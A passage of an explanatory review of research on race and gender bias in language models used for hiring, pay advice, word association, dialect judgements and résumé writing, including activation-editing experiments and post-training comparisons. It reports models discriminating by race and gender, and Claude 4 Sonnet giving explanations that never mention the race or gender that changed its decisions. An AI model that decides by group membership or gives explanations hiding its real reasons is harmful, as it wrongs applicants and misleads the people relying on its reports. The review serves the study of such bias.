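In the simple version of the test, four open models had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added the employer's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. With details about Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

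Across all the settings, average gaps reached 12 points, and some combinations of model, company and instruction reached 15. The added detail changed the size of the gaps, but whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The gender gaps were generally smaller.

Part of the increase came from the models becoming more selective. Mistral accepted about 87% of candidates in the simple test and 40% in the realistic one. On the log-odds scale, which accounts for this difference, Mistral's racial gap grew roughly two and a half times, from about 0.18 to 0.46, compared with more than five times in percentage points. Greater selectivity explains a good deal of the change, but the model's preference also seems to have been stronger in the realistic test.

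Asking the three commercial models for a short explanation before the decision removed the gap that the Meta details had produced. The gap returned when Karvonen and Marks told the models to accept only candidates in about the top 10%. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and none of the model's explanations mentioned either. In one case, the model accepted "Tamika Williams", citing 20 years of experience and a background in leadership. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, citing his military experience and an outdated résumé format.

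Karvonen and Marks deleted all the language about diversity from the text taken from Meta's careers page, because it might have encouraged the models to favour minority candidates. The gaps stayed about the same, and the preference also appeared with text from General Motors and Palantir.

Realistic detail doesn't always produce gaps this large. Gao and colleagues used real job postings and mostly found much smaller ones. Karvonen and Marks used company descriptions but no detailed job descriptions, and résumés from only one field. Their results show that a model can pass a simple test and fail a more detailed one, but they don't establish how large the gap usually is for models in actual use.

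### Editing race and gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also investigated what inside the models produces the gap. As a language model reads text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. Earlier research had found that a concept often corresponds to a direction in these numbers, so shifting the activations along that direction makes the concept stronger or weaker.

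To find a direction for race, the researchers ran each open model on invented texts about Black people and about White people. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. After some rescaling, this gave them a direction **u** for each layer, and they calculated the midpoint *b* between the two groups along it. They did the same for gender. Then, while the model read real résumés, they replaced each activation **v** with

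**v′** = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*) **u**

The term **v** · **u** measures how far the activation lies along the race direction. The formula sets that value to the midpoint for every candidate and leaves everything perpendicular to the direction unchanged. The name remains in the model's input, but that direction no longer distinguishes a Black candidate from a White one.

The editing reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to below 1 point. The anti-bias instructions were present throughout, but had failed to do this on their own. On a standard test of general knowledge, two of the models lost less than half a point, while the two Gemma-3 models lost 1.1 and 3.7 points.

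The experiment is good evidence that the models' internal representations of race and gender help cause the preference, because changing them changed the decisions. A further test supports this. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and gave candidates an alumni affiliation with either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. Editing the same race direction, which came from texts unrelated to colleges, greatly reduced that gap too.

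However, the directions may contain more than race and gender. In the realistic test, editing raised the share of candidates that Gemma-3 12B accepted from 54% to 67% and lowered Mistral's from 40% to 33%. The edits therefore changed how strict the models were as well as how they treated each group. The researchers could not edit the closed commercial models, and the method does not explain why the models came to connect race or gender with a "yes".

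### The wording of the advert

Deleting Meta's diversity language suggested that such wording matters little. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, found a large effect in a much starker test. They wrote 20 pairs of job adverts with the same title. In each pair, one advert used inclusive language, such as welcoming candidates from underrepresented backgrounds, and the other used coded exclusionary language, such as "seamless cultural fit" and "polished professional style".

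Six small open models read each advert and a candidate profile that gave a race but no qualifications. Acting as a recruitment agent, each model rated from 1 to 10 how strongly it would recommend the job to the candidate. In a separate test, each model played a job seeker of a given race and rated its interest in the job. The table shows the average scores.

| Race | Agent, inclusive advert | Agent, exclusionary advert | Job seeker, inclusive advert | Job seeker, exclusionary advert |
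|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 8.11 | 7.42 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | 8.48 | 6.88 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | 8.52 | 7.27 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | 8.43 | 7.35 |
| Not stated | Not tested | Not tested | 8.18 | 7.45 |

With inclusive adverts, the agents gave Black candidates an average of 1.29 points more than White candidates. Exclusionary wording lowered everyone's scores, but it lowered Black candidates' scores most, shrinking their lead to 0.09 points. White candidates still had the lowest average. Among the individual models, only Mistral clearly reversed the preference, scoring non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones.

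The job-seeker scores reversed on average. With exclusionary adverts, the models expressed less interest when playing a Black, Hispanic or Asian applicant than when playing a White one.

The models were asked how well a job suited a person, not whom an employer should hire. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the lower agent scores as a penalty on non-White candidates, but the models may have given lower scores to workplaces that seemed unwelcoming to someone of the candidate's race, as a careful human adviser might. The job-seeker scores fit this interpretation, so the results can't show that the same wording would make a model reject non-White applicants.

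The empty profiles probably also enlarged the effect, since the models had no information beyond the advert and the race label. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and full résumés, which may be why removing the diversity language made little difference in their tests.

The same study varied the gendered wording of job adverts, using words such as "competitive" and "decisive" in some and "collaborative" and "supportive" in others. Women scored 6.72 with the competitive adverts and 7.53 with the collaborative ones, while men scored 6.85 and 7.11. Men's lead of 0.13 points thus became a lead of 0.42 points for women. The job titles also differed between the two sets, but women's scores still rose by 0.69 points when the models saw only the descriptions.

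### Occupation and pay

Averaging an audit's results over many jobs can hide which group a model prefers for each kind of work. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, examined this with 332,044 real adverts from an Indian government job portal. They gave six open models the text of each advert and asked which of two equally qualified candidates to call back, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X". The models saw no résumés, so the candidates differed only in gender and the order in which they were named.

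They ran the test with the names in both orders. The table also gives the average of the two results, which removes most of the effect of order. The last column compares the advertised pay of the jobs for which each model chose women with that of the jobs for which it chose men.

| Model | Women chosen, original order | Women chosen, order reversed | Average | Pay in jobs where the model chose women |
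|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 1% | 100% | 51% | 57% lower |
| Qwen2.5 | 17% | 20% | 18% | 13% lower |
| Llama-3.1 | 41% | 41% | 41% | 9% lower |
| Granite-3.1 | 61% | 80% | 70% | 9% lower |
| Llama-3 | 73% | 99% | 86% | 16% higher |
| Gemma-2 | 87% | 99% | 93% | 48% lower |

Testing names in only one order can be very misleading. Ministral appeared to reject women almost completely in one order, but chose them almost every time when the names were reversed. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi conclude that most of the models tend to favour men, especially for better-paid jobs. But in the table, averaged over both orders, three models favoured women, two favoured men, and Ministral had no overall preference.

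The conclusion about pay has better support, but it depends on an adjustment. For each advert, the researchers recorded each model's probability of choosing the woman. To make the models comparable, they then set each model's cutoff so that it chose women for half of the jobs. After this, five of the six models chose women for jobs that paid less on average.

Without the adjustment, only three did, and Ministral's pay difference favoured women. Its very large figure in the table is therefore fragile, especially because the order of the names almost entirely determined its answers. Only 36% of the adverts gave a salary.

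The pay differences come largely from which occupations the models chose women for. Llama-3.1 chose women for 31% of construction jobs and 50% of personal care jobs. Its unadjusted pay gap was small, and the gap disappeared when the researchers compared similar jobs within the same occupation and state. Gemma-2 chose women for most jobs but still assigned them to the worse-paid ones.

Rozado found a similar pattern in his résumé study. The models preferred women in all 70 professions, although the result for carpenters was not statistically significant. The preference was stronger in professions that employed more women (a correlation of 0.48). Models can therefore show a counter-stereotypical preference for women overall and still follow an ordinary stereotype about which jobs suit them.

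The role a prompt assigns to the model can also reverse the result. When Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi told Llama-3.1 to answer as someone very open to new experience, the share of women it chose rose from 41% to 95%. When they told it to answer as a disagreeable person, the share fell to 11%, and the model refused to choose in 64% of cases, often on the grounds that the choice was discriminatory.

### Asking about pay instead of hiring

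The direction of the preference can also change when the candidate and the job stay the same and only the question differs. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven models 120 real résumés from 24 fields, varying the names or pronouns. They asked in separate queries how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and what salary to offer.

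Across all the models, women were 14.46% more likely than men to get a "yes" to hiring, and they generally received higher ratings for their qualifications. But all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money. An audit of these models would therefore have found a preference for women if it tested hiring decisions, but usually a preference for men if it tested salary offers.

Both differences warrant some caution. With the basic prompt and gendered names, the hiring gap was statistically significant in only two of six models. The largest pay gap was 11 cents on the dollar, for consultants assessed by Mistral, and it fell below 3 cents when the researchers combined all fields. The work began as a 2024 master's thesis, and the models it tested, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are now several generations old.

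Gerszberg and colleagues also added a sentence telling the model to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating candidates fairly. With gendered names, the number of models with a significant hiring gap rose from two to five. The appeal to diversity may have led these models to favour women more, even though it also asked them to be unbiased. Legal warnings, by contrast, had reduced Claude 2.0's preferences.

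## Why do tests of association, dialect and written text often point the other way?

In the audits described so far, models mostly made an explicit decision about a person whose group they could infer from a label, name or college. Researchers also test models less directly, by having them sort words, judge a speaker from a line of dialect, match résumés to job adverts, or write résumés themselves. In these tests, models often favour men or White people, sometimes the same models that showed the opposite preference in the audits. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, slightly favoured women in Gao and colleagues' audit but shows ordinary stereotypes in the word test below.

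### Word association

Psychologists have long used the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words with two computer keys. If someone sorts faster when "women" shares a key with "family" than when it shares one with "career", psychologists infer that the person associates women more closely with family than with career.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, adapted this test for language models, and published a later version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They give a model a shuffled list of words and tell it to write one of two names or group labels after each. Call the labels *a* and *b*, and the words stereotypically linked to them *A* and *B*. If N(*a*, *A*) is the number of *A* words that the model gives to *a*, the score is

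score = N(*a*, *A*) / [N(*a*, *A*) + N(*a*, *B*)] + N(*b*, *B*) / [N(*b*, *A*) + N(*b*, *B*)] − 1

A score of 1 means that the model paired every word with the stereotypical label, 0 means no association, and −1 means a complete reversal. In one answer, GPT-4 paired "girl" with five of seven humanities subjects and two of seven sciences, and "boy" with the rest. That answer's score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black", for a score of 1.

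Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes and found significant associations for 19. Most followed the stereotype, although associations with sexual orientation tended to be positive. GPT-4 had looked almost unbiased on older tests, including the 70 decision scenarios that Tamkin and colleagues wrote to test Claude 2.0.

Even a faint association can produce a score of 1, because the model must choose a label for every word and may lean slightly the same way each time. The words "black" and "white" also have figurative meanings unrelated to race. When the researchers used African or Arab names, the racial scores were lower, though still above zero, so the labels probably account for some of the most extreme results.

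Bai and colleagues also tested whether the associations carry over into decisions. In one task, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial post. It tended to recommend the White candidate for the executive post. Scores on the word tests predicted such choices, but the researchers had designed the decision tasks to match those tests, so some agreement was likely.

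The executive and secretary task seems to contradict the hiring audits, but a model can produce both results. Suppose a model gives women a bonus *g* for any job, adds *m* if the job is stereotypically female, and subtracts *m* if it is stereotypically male. When a woman and an equally qualified man compete for the executive post alone, she leads by *g* − *m*. When the model must give each of them one of the two posts, the advantage of making her the secretary is

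(*g* + *m*) − (*g* − *m*) = 2*m*

A test that gives everyone a role can't detect a general preference for women or Black candidates, because the preference adds the same amount whichever role they get. Suppose a model adds 3 points to a woman's score for any post, and 1 point to the score of anyone who fits the post's stereotype. It would prefer a woman to a man for either a secretarial post or a stereotypically male one, but would make her the secretary if it had to place them both. Results from tests that pair racial groups with pleasant and unpleasant words are harder to reconcile with the audits, because a general preference for Black people should affect those pairings.

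Recent models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and this lowers the word scores of some. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) tested 15 of the stereotypes 50 times each, with and without reasoning.

| Model | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without), o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
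| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the most informative because the researchers compared the same model with reasoning on and off, whereas the first row compares two different OpenAI models.

Apsel and Jones then repeated the test with words that have nothing to do with social groups. The word "cause" is neutral but usually appears with bad things, such as damage or illness, while "restore" usually appears with good ones. Overall, the models linked words like "cause" to unpleasant words and words like "restore" to pleasant ones, and reasoning did not reduce the effect. Reasoning therefore does not seem to weaken associations in general. Apsel and Jones suggest that it lets some models apply values they learned in training, which cover race and gender but not verbs like "cause". Similarly, *Could you be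 wrong* (2025) describes ChatGPT pointing out the bias in its own word pairings when a user asked how it might be wrong.

### When a stereotype produces a favourable decision

Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, gave seven models a word association test. The models mostly paired unpleasant words with "transgender" and pleasant ones with "cisgender", the term for people whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth. The same models then saw pairs of fictitious patients, one transgender and one cisgender, and chose which of the two would get an appointment.

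The OpenAI and Gemini models favoured the transgender patient for tests for HIV and other sexually transmitted infections, and for mental health care. Most models favoured the cisgender patient for gynaecology and breast care. When asked directly, all the models agreed that both patients deserved equal treatment.

A stereotype that links transgender people with HIV probably explains the preference for them in HIV testing, and the same kind of stereotype put them at a disadvantage in gynaecology. An audit that covered only HIV tests would have found only the preference for a disadvantaged group. When Hirsch and colleagues added symptoms of equal urgency to both files, the gaps shrank but did not disappear.

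### Dialect

A person's way of writing can indicate their race without a label or a name. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, collected texts in African American English and matched them with versions in Standard American English. One text begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its match begins "I am so happy". They put each text into a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with various adjectives.

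When the prompt mentioned Black people openly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced mostly flattering adjectives. When only the dialect differed, all five models in the study linked African American English with more negative adjectives than Americans had chosen for Black people in any of the comparable surveys, which go back to 1933.

The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's only statement was one of the texts, they convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the others. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. Training on human feedback had improved what the models said about Black people but not how they judged the dialect.

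The study is the strongest evidence that a model can describe a group favorably and still treat its members badly. But it has two weaknesses as a guide to current audits. Changing the dialect alters much more of the text than changing a name, so some of the effect on jobs may be a penalty for informal writing by anyone. The newest of the five models, GPT-4, came out in 2023, so the percentages come from systems several generations old.

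More recently, *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026) reported that Johns Hopkins University researchers found that chatbots gave less formal and less complex replies to language associated with women. This shows that chatbots respond to how a person writes. It is weaker evidence of a penalty, because a chatbot that only matched its user's style might do the same.

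### Matching résumés to job adverts

Some hiring software uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the job advert and every résumé, and ranks the résumés by how close they are to the advert. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, **a** and **b**:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

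Wilson and Caliskan used three such models to rank more than 500 public résumés for nine occupations, after adding names associated with a race and gender. According to Brookings, White-associated names had the advantage in 85.1% of the tests, Black-associated names in 8.6%, and neither in 6.3%. Across the 27 tests for gender, men's names had the advantage in 51.9%, women's names in 11.1%, and neither in 37%.

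These percentages are shares of tests, not of applicants. In the gender results, 51.9% means 14 of the 27 combinations of model and occupation. A test counts the same whether the advantage in it was large or small, so the 85.1% does not mean that a White applicant would beat a Black applicant 85% of the time, and it can't be compared with a percentage-point gap from a chat model.

Unlike a chat model, an embedding model also doesn't write answers, so raters can't reward them and developers can't train it to refuse. Developers train it to place related texts close together, usually with little or no safety tuning, so it can easily retain links between names and occupations from its training text. The name "Todd" may move a résumé slightly closer to an advert simply because similar names often appear near similar job descriptions. The results therefore don't contradict the finding that chat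 models favour Black candidates, but they matter to employers, who may use an embedding model to choose which résumés a chat model or a recruiter sees.

### Résumés that models write

A standard paired test gives both candidates the same file, so it can't show what happens when a model writes the file. *Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, examined both how models write files and how they judge them. Elass and colleagues (2024) had preregistered the plan in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. They would tell a model that a job seeker was a woman or a man, or leave gender out.

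In the main experiment, six models each wrote 60 résumés for each of 98 occupations, 35,280 in total. *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the study, lists the models as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, xAI's Grok 4.1, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. Women's résumés more often described the applicant as friendly, helpful and willing to take on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a separate program trained to guess the intended gender from the remaining text was right 81% of the time.

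The models then scored the résumés. Women and men scored almost the same on average across all occupations. Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold at most 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same margin where they hold more than 80%. In a simulated shortlist for the most male-dominated occupations, women's selection rate was 4.8 percentage points lower than men's.

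The wording of the résumés caused only part of this. When the researchers changed the stated gender on a finished résumé, the models scored it differently. More detail about education and experience reduced the differences in wording but not the bias in scoring. Asking the models to be neutral made little difference. Telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, according to SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), which collected reactions from other academics.

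Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School argues that earlier studies disagreed because opposite effects in different occupations cancel out in an average. This can explain why one audit finds a preference for women and another, covering different jobs, finds none. But it can't explain why the models Rozado tested chose women more often even in mostly male professions. The overall averages may not conflict much, because the preference in Rozado's study nearly vanished when the models rated candidates one at a time. The studies still disagree about whether models penalize women in male-dominated occupations.

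Models can also change a candidate's age. In 2025, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues published a study in *Nature* on how women's ages appear online and in AI output. According to Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*, the researchers first surveyed 1.4 million images and videos. More than 6,000 people judged the ages of those shown and consistently rated women as younger than men. The article adds that the researchers found the same pattern with nine language models, across 3,495 occupations and social roles. The pattern was strongest in high-status, well-paid work.

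ChatGPT reproduced the pattern when it wrote résumés. Stanford University (2025) reports that the model made women younger and less experienced than men, and that older men received higher ratings even when the starting information was the same. An ordinary paired test would miss the difference in age and experience because the auditor gives both candidates the same graduation date and work history.

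Models don't always write about men and women differently. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a model with a neutral prompt wrote career essays about male and female subjects and gave each group a stereotypically male occupation 67.5% of the time. It hardly ever gave either group a stereotypically female one. The model treated the two groups equally in this respect, but it defaulted to male-typed work for both.

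### Multiple-choice questions

Developers often report results from BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. In one item, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a taxi through an app, and the question is who was uncomfortable using the phone. The short version doesn't say, so the right answer is that there isn't enough information. A longer version adds a sentence that gives the answer. Across the benchmark, the right answer fits the stereotype in half of the longer versions and goes against it in the rest.

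For the clear items, the bias score is

*s* = 2 × (stereotypical answers / all answers that name a person) − 1

A model that gets every item right scores zero. For the ambiguous items, the researchers multiply *s* by the share of wrong answers, so a model that usually chooses the correct answer, "not enough info", scores close to zero. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4 chose it on 98% of the ambiguous items, so its score on them had to be between −0.02 and 0.02.

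The score turns negative when a model gives more anti-stereotypical answers than stereotypical ones. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 clear items right and answers "can't tell" on the other five, where the stereotypical answer is true. Its score is 2 × 45/95 − 1, or about −0.05. Several Claude models released in 2025 had slightly negative scores on the clear items, according to Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

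A negative score can reflect reluctance to give a stereotypical answer that the text supports, rather than a counter-stereotypical preference. In the taxi item, saying that the grandfather struggled with the phone neither helps nor harms him. The score therefore can't show whether a model would hire an older applicant, and a score of zero can't rule out a preference in hiring.

### Can all of these results be true?

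One possible explanation is that models have learned not to disadvantage people whose race or gender is stated, but haven't learned to apply this rule to indirect signals such as dialect. The table compares the tests with this explanation in mind, and includes salary advice, which the next paragraphs discuss.

| Test | How the model learns the group | What the model does | Who usually comes out ahead |
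|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring decisions | Label, name or college | Accepts or chooses a candidate | Women and Black candidates |
| Word association | Label or name | Assigns words to groups | White people, and men for career words |
| Executive and secretary | Label or name | Gives each person one job | White people and men get the higher-status role |
| Dialect | Wording of a text | Describes or judges the speaker | Speakers of Standard American English |
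| Text matching | Name | Measures similarity to an advert | White and male names |
| Résumé scoring by occupation | Label | Rates suitability | The gender that already dominates the job |
| Salary advice | Label or name | Suggests a figure | Men |

The dialect results fit this explanation well, and so does the drop in word scores when some models reason first, but several other results don't. The word tests often state the group outright. In the résumé study, changing the stated gender was enough to change a score. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges even with the names removed, so an indirect signal can also produce a preference for Black candidates.

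Salary advice is another counterexample. The first experiment in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) stated the candidate's gender in 6,000 queries. Men received higher recommendations in all six combinations of occupation and age, by an average of $2,408 (95% confidence interval: $2,097 to $2,720). In a second experiment, four models recommended higher salaries for men in 80,000 queries that indicated gender only by name. If stating a person's gender were enough to trigger a protective rule, the difference in the first experiment should have been small or reversed.

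A better explanation for most of the conflict is that the tests measure different things. A hiring decision is a judgement about what should happen to someone, while a salary recommendation is partly a forecast of what the market pays, and women earn less on average. Word pairings and invented résumés also draw on what is typical. A model that has learned both the facts of an unequal labour market and a norm against discrimination could favour a woman for a job and still suggest a lower salary for her. The lower salary can still harm her, because she may take it as an objective estimate and ask for less.

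People show a similar split. In *An Unintentional, Robust, and Replicable Pro-Black Bias in Social Behavior* (2016), Axt, Ebersole and Nosek had participants choose applicants for an academic honour society from files that varied in qualifications and included a photograph of a Black or White person. On average, participants preferred White people in an association test and in their stated attitudes, but they set a lower bar for Black applicants. This was true even of participants who wanted to be fair and thought they had been.

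Association tests are poor predictors of which group a decision will favor, even when people make the decision. Apsel and Jones note that implicit and explicit measures of human bias are only weakly correlated, and that many psychologists now think implicit associations reflect what people encounter in their surroundings rather than hidden personal beliefs. On this view, GPT-4's word pairings reveal a great deal about the text it learned from, but they don't show that its preference for women or Black candidates in a hiring test is fake.

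Some of the conflict is also an artefact of the tests. The figurative meanings of "black" and "white" inflate some word scores, and forced choices can exaggerate a preference in either direction. But artefacts can't easily explain why models suggested lower salaries for women in both experiments, or why they wrote such different résumés for men and women.

The dialect study is the hardest to reconcile with the hiring audits, because its models also made decisions about people but decided against speakers of African American English. A model could favour an applicant named Jamal over one named Greg when their files are otherwise identical, and still mark Jamal down if he writes his cover letter in African American English. A paired test that changes only the name would not detect that penalty.

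## Does safety tuning cause the preference?

Arcuschin and colleagues suggest the overcorrection hypothesis as a possible explanation for the one-sided results of their audit, but say they have no direct evidence for it. Tamkin and colleagues had earlier made a similar conjecture about Claude 2.0, and another about the raters.

The hypothesis makes three claims about how a model changes in training. The base model starts with a bias against the group, safety tuning pushes against that bias, and the push carries the model past equal treatment. If *b* is the advantage that a model gives to women, with zero for equal treatment, overcorrection requires

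*b*(base) < 0 < *b*(post-trained)

Most audits test only finished models, so they can confirm that a model favours women but not that post-training overcorrected an earlier bias against them. If the base model already favoured women and post-training strengthened that preference, there was no such bias to overcorrect. The researcher also has to show that safety tuning caused the change, since post-training includes other kinds of training.

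Arcuschin and colleagues suggest two tests. One compares a base model with its post-trained version. The other varies the occupation, to see whether models favour women as engineers as well as nurses. Varying the occupation is less useful here because it can show how widespread a preference is but not when the model acquired it.

### Models before and after post-training

Wang and colleagues made the before-and-after comparison with 20 post-trained models and nine base models, on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they took the typical requirements from O*NET, a US government database, and invented 100 candidates with varying education, experience, grades and skills. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions of the candidates' past jobs, without names or pronouns.

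Each candidate's résumé came in eight versions, one for every combination of male or female, White or Black, and disabled or not. A short block of personal details stated all three. The researchers drew 400 pairs of different candidates per occupation from the resulting 800 résumés, which gave 70,800 choices per model across 177 occupations. For each choice, the model was given the job requirements and two résumés, and output "1" or "2".

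Taken together, the 20 post-trained models chose women 13% more often, Black candidates 8% more often and disabled candidates 6% less often. The earlier figure of 9% for race is the average of the models' separate results. Being a woman helped about as much as an extra year of education, and being Black about as much as an extra eight months. Every post-trained model favoured women and 18 of the 20 favoured Black candidates, but some models favoured disabled candidates while others disfavoured them. The effects of race and gender were additive, so Black men had an advantage over White men, unlike in An and colleagues' audit of GPT-3.5.

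To isolate post-training, Wang and colleagues compared ten pairs of base and post-trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families. They extended the logistic regression described earlier with a term for post-training:

log odds of choosing *i* over *j* = (β + γ × *post*) × (difference in group) + similar terms for each qualification

Here *post* is 1 for a post-trained model and 0 for a base model, so β is the base models' preference and γ is the amount that post-training added. For women, β was 0.0255 and γ was 0.1008, an increase of 396%. The advantage for Black candidates rose by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates rose by 152%.

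These percentages are large partly because the starting values were tiny. Between evenly matched candidates, the base models would choose the woman about 50.6 times in 100, and the post-trained models about 53.2 times. The figures for Black candidates are 50.5 and 52.4, and for disabled candidates 49.1 and 47.8.

Both models in a pair share the same architecture and pretraining, so the comparison is good evidence that post-training made group membership matter more. The effect may come from a part of post-training other than safety tuning.

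### Preferences compared with qualifications

Post-training also changed how the models treated the rest of the résumé. The base models chose almost at random, and education, experience and grades hardly affected their answers. A base model may not treat the prompt as a task. After post-training, the weights on qualifications were 235% to 352% higher.

This matters because a logistic regression can't fully separate weak preferences from noisy choices. If a model often answers at random, all its coefficients shrink towards zero, including those for race and gender. Once the model learns to do the task, they all grow. A fairer test of whether training specifically taught a model to favour women would compare how much that preference grows with how much the weights on qualifications grow. Wang and colleagues don't make this comparison, but their coefficients are enough to calculate it. The last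 column divides the post-trained figure by the base figure.

| Coefficient | Base models | Post-trained models | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.0255 | 0.1263 | 5.0 times |
| Black | 0.0187 | 0.0960 | 5.1 times |
| Disabled | −0.0345 | −0.0871 | 2.5 times |
| Year of education | 0.0214 | 0.0967 | 4.5 times |
| Year of work experience | 0.0938 | 0.3994 | 4.3 times |
| General skills | 0.0741 | 0.3041 | 4.1 times |
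| Grades | 0.1422 | 0.4964 | 3.5 times |
| Technology skills | 0.0881 | 0.2953 | 3.4 times |

Relative to education, the preference for women grew by a factor of only

4.95 / 4.52 ≈ 1.1

The preference for women was about 1.1 to 1.5 times as large in the post-trained models as in the base models, depending on which qualification it is measured against, and it grew most relative to technology skills. The preference for Black candidates grew by about the same range. Being a woman had the same effect as about 1.2 extra years of education in the base models and 1.3 in the post-trained ones.

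Even this modest growth is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the base models' preference for women runs from about 0.017 to 0.034. Depending on the true value, the preference could have fallen slightly relative to qualifications or roughly doubled.

The penalty for disabled candidates grew in absolute terms from the base models to the post-trained ones, but it grew less than the weight on any qualification, so it shrank by about 25% to 44% relative to those weights. Being disabled had the same effect as having about 1.6 fewer years of education in the base models and about 0.9 fewer in the post-trained ones.

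The absolute change still matters to applicants, because gender or race is more likely to determine the choice between closely matched ones with a post-trained model than with a base model. But most of the fivefold growth seems to come from the models becoming more decisive about everything.

Post-training has a similar effect on choices unrelated to hiring. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) put 4,442 questions with no single right answer, such as a request to name a random butterfly, to each version of Olmo-3-7B 30 times. The base model gave the same answer more than 65% of the time on 17.8% of the questions, and the fully post-trained model did so on 51.5%.

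### Did the base models start with the opposite bias?

The base models in Wang and colleagues' study already leaned slightly towards women and Black candidates, so on average they had no bias against these groups for safety tuning to overcorrect. The results fit better with tuning amplifying an existing preference than reversing the opposite one.

Bone and colleagues tested a different set of ten pairs and used names instead of stated labels. They gave one of two candidates a distinctively Black or White, male or female name and measured how often each model chose that candidate. Post-training raised Black candidates' chances of being chosen by 1.5 percentage points and women's by 1.1. Wang and colleagues' results are closer to these than they look, because their increases of 413% and 396% amount to about 1.9 and 2.5 percentage points between evenly matched candidates.

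Without Google's Gemma 3 and IBM's Granite 4, the average shift for race is close to zero and not significant. Before post-training, these two models were clearly biased against Black candidates, by 7.1 and 6.5 points respectively. After post-training, the gap was 0.2 points against Black candidates in Gemma 3 and 1.0 point in their favour in Granite 4.

Gemma 3 and Granite 4 therefore had the starting bias that the hypothesis describes, but post-training mostly just removed it. Granite 4 ended up slightly favouring Black candidates, as did Qwen 3.5, which started with a much smaller bias against them. Across all ten pairs, the number of models that significantly favoured White candidates fell from three to none after post-training, while the number that significantly favoured Black candidates stayed at five.

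Seven of the ten base models significantly favoured women and none significantly favoured men, so there was no bias towards men to correct. The average shift towards women was 1.1 points, but it falls to 0.5 without Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3, whose preference for women rose from 3.3 points to 9.8.

Bone and colleagues' results also support comparing the effect of demographics with that of qualifications. On average, measures of how well the candidates matched the job explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% in the post-trained models'. Race, gender and age together explained 1.5% in the base models and 1.6% in the post-trained models.

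Safety tuning may still have strengthened a preference for women that the base model already had. Developers may have expected a bias against women and trained against it without checking how the base model behaved in hiring decisions. If this training had targeted stereotypes about particular jobs, the preference for women should have grown most in male-dominated occupations. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference of that kind, although the preference did grow more in better-paid occupations.

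Gao and colleagues report a shift between model generations from favouring White names to favouring Black names. This looks more like a true reversal, but it depends on a single old model.

### The safety data in Olmo 3

Wang and colleagues looked for a link between safety tuning and the preference in Olmo 3's open training data. They used language models to sort the 110,295 safety examples by how deeply they dealt with gender, race or disability. The broadest category covered any mention of the group. A narrower one covered how people in the group are or should be treated, and the narrowest covered arguments for the group's equal standing. People who checked samples agreed with about 98% or 99% of the classifications.

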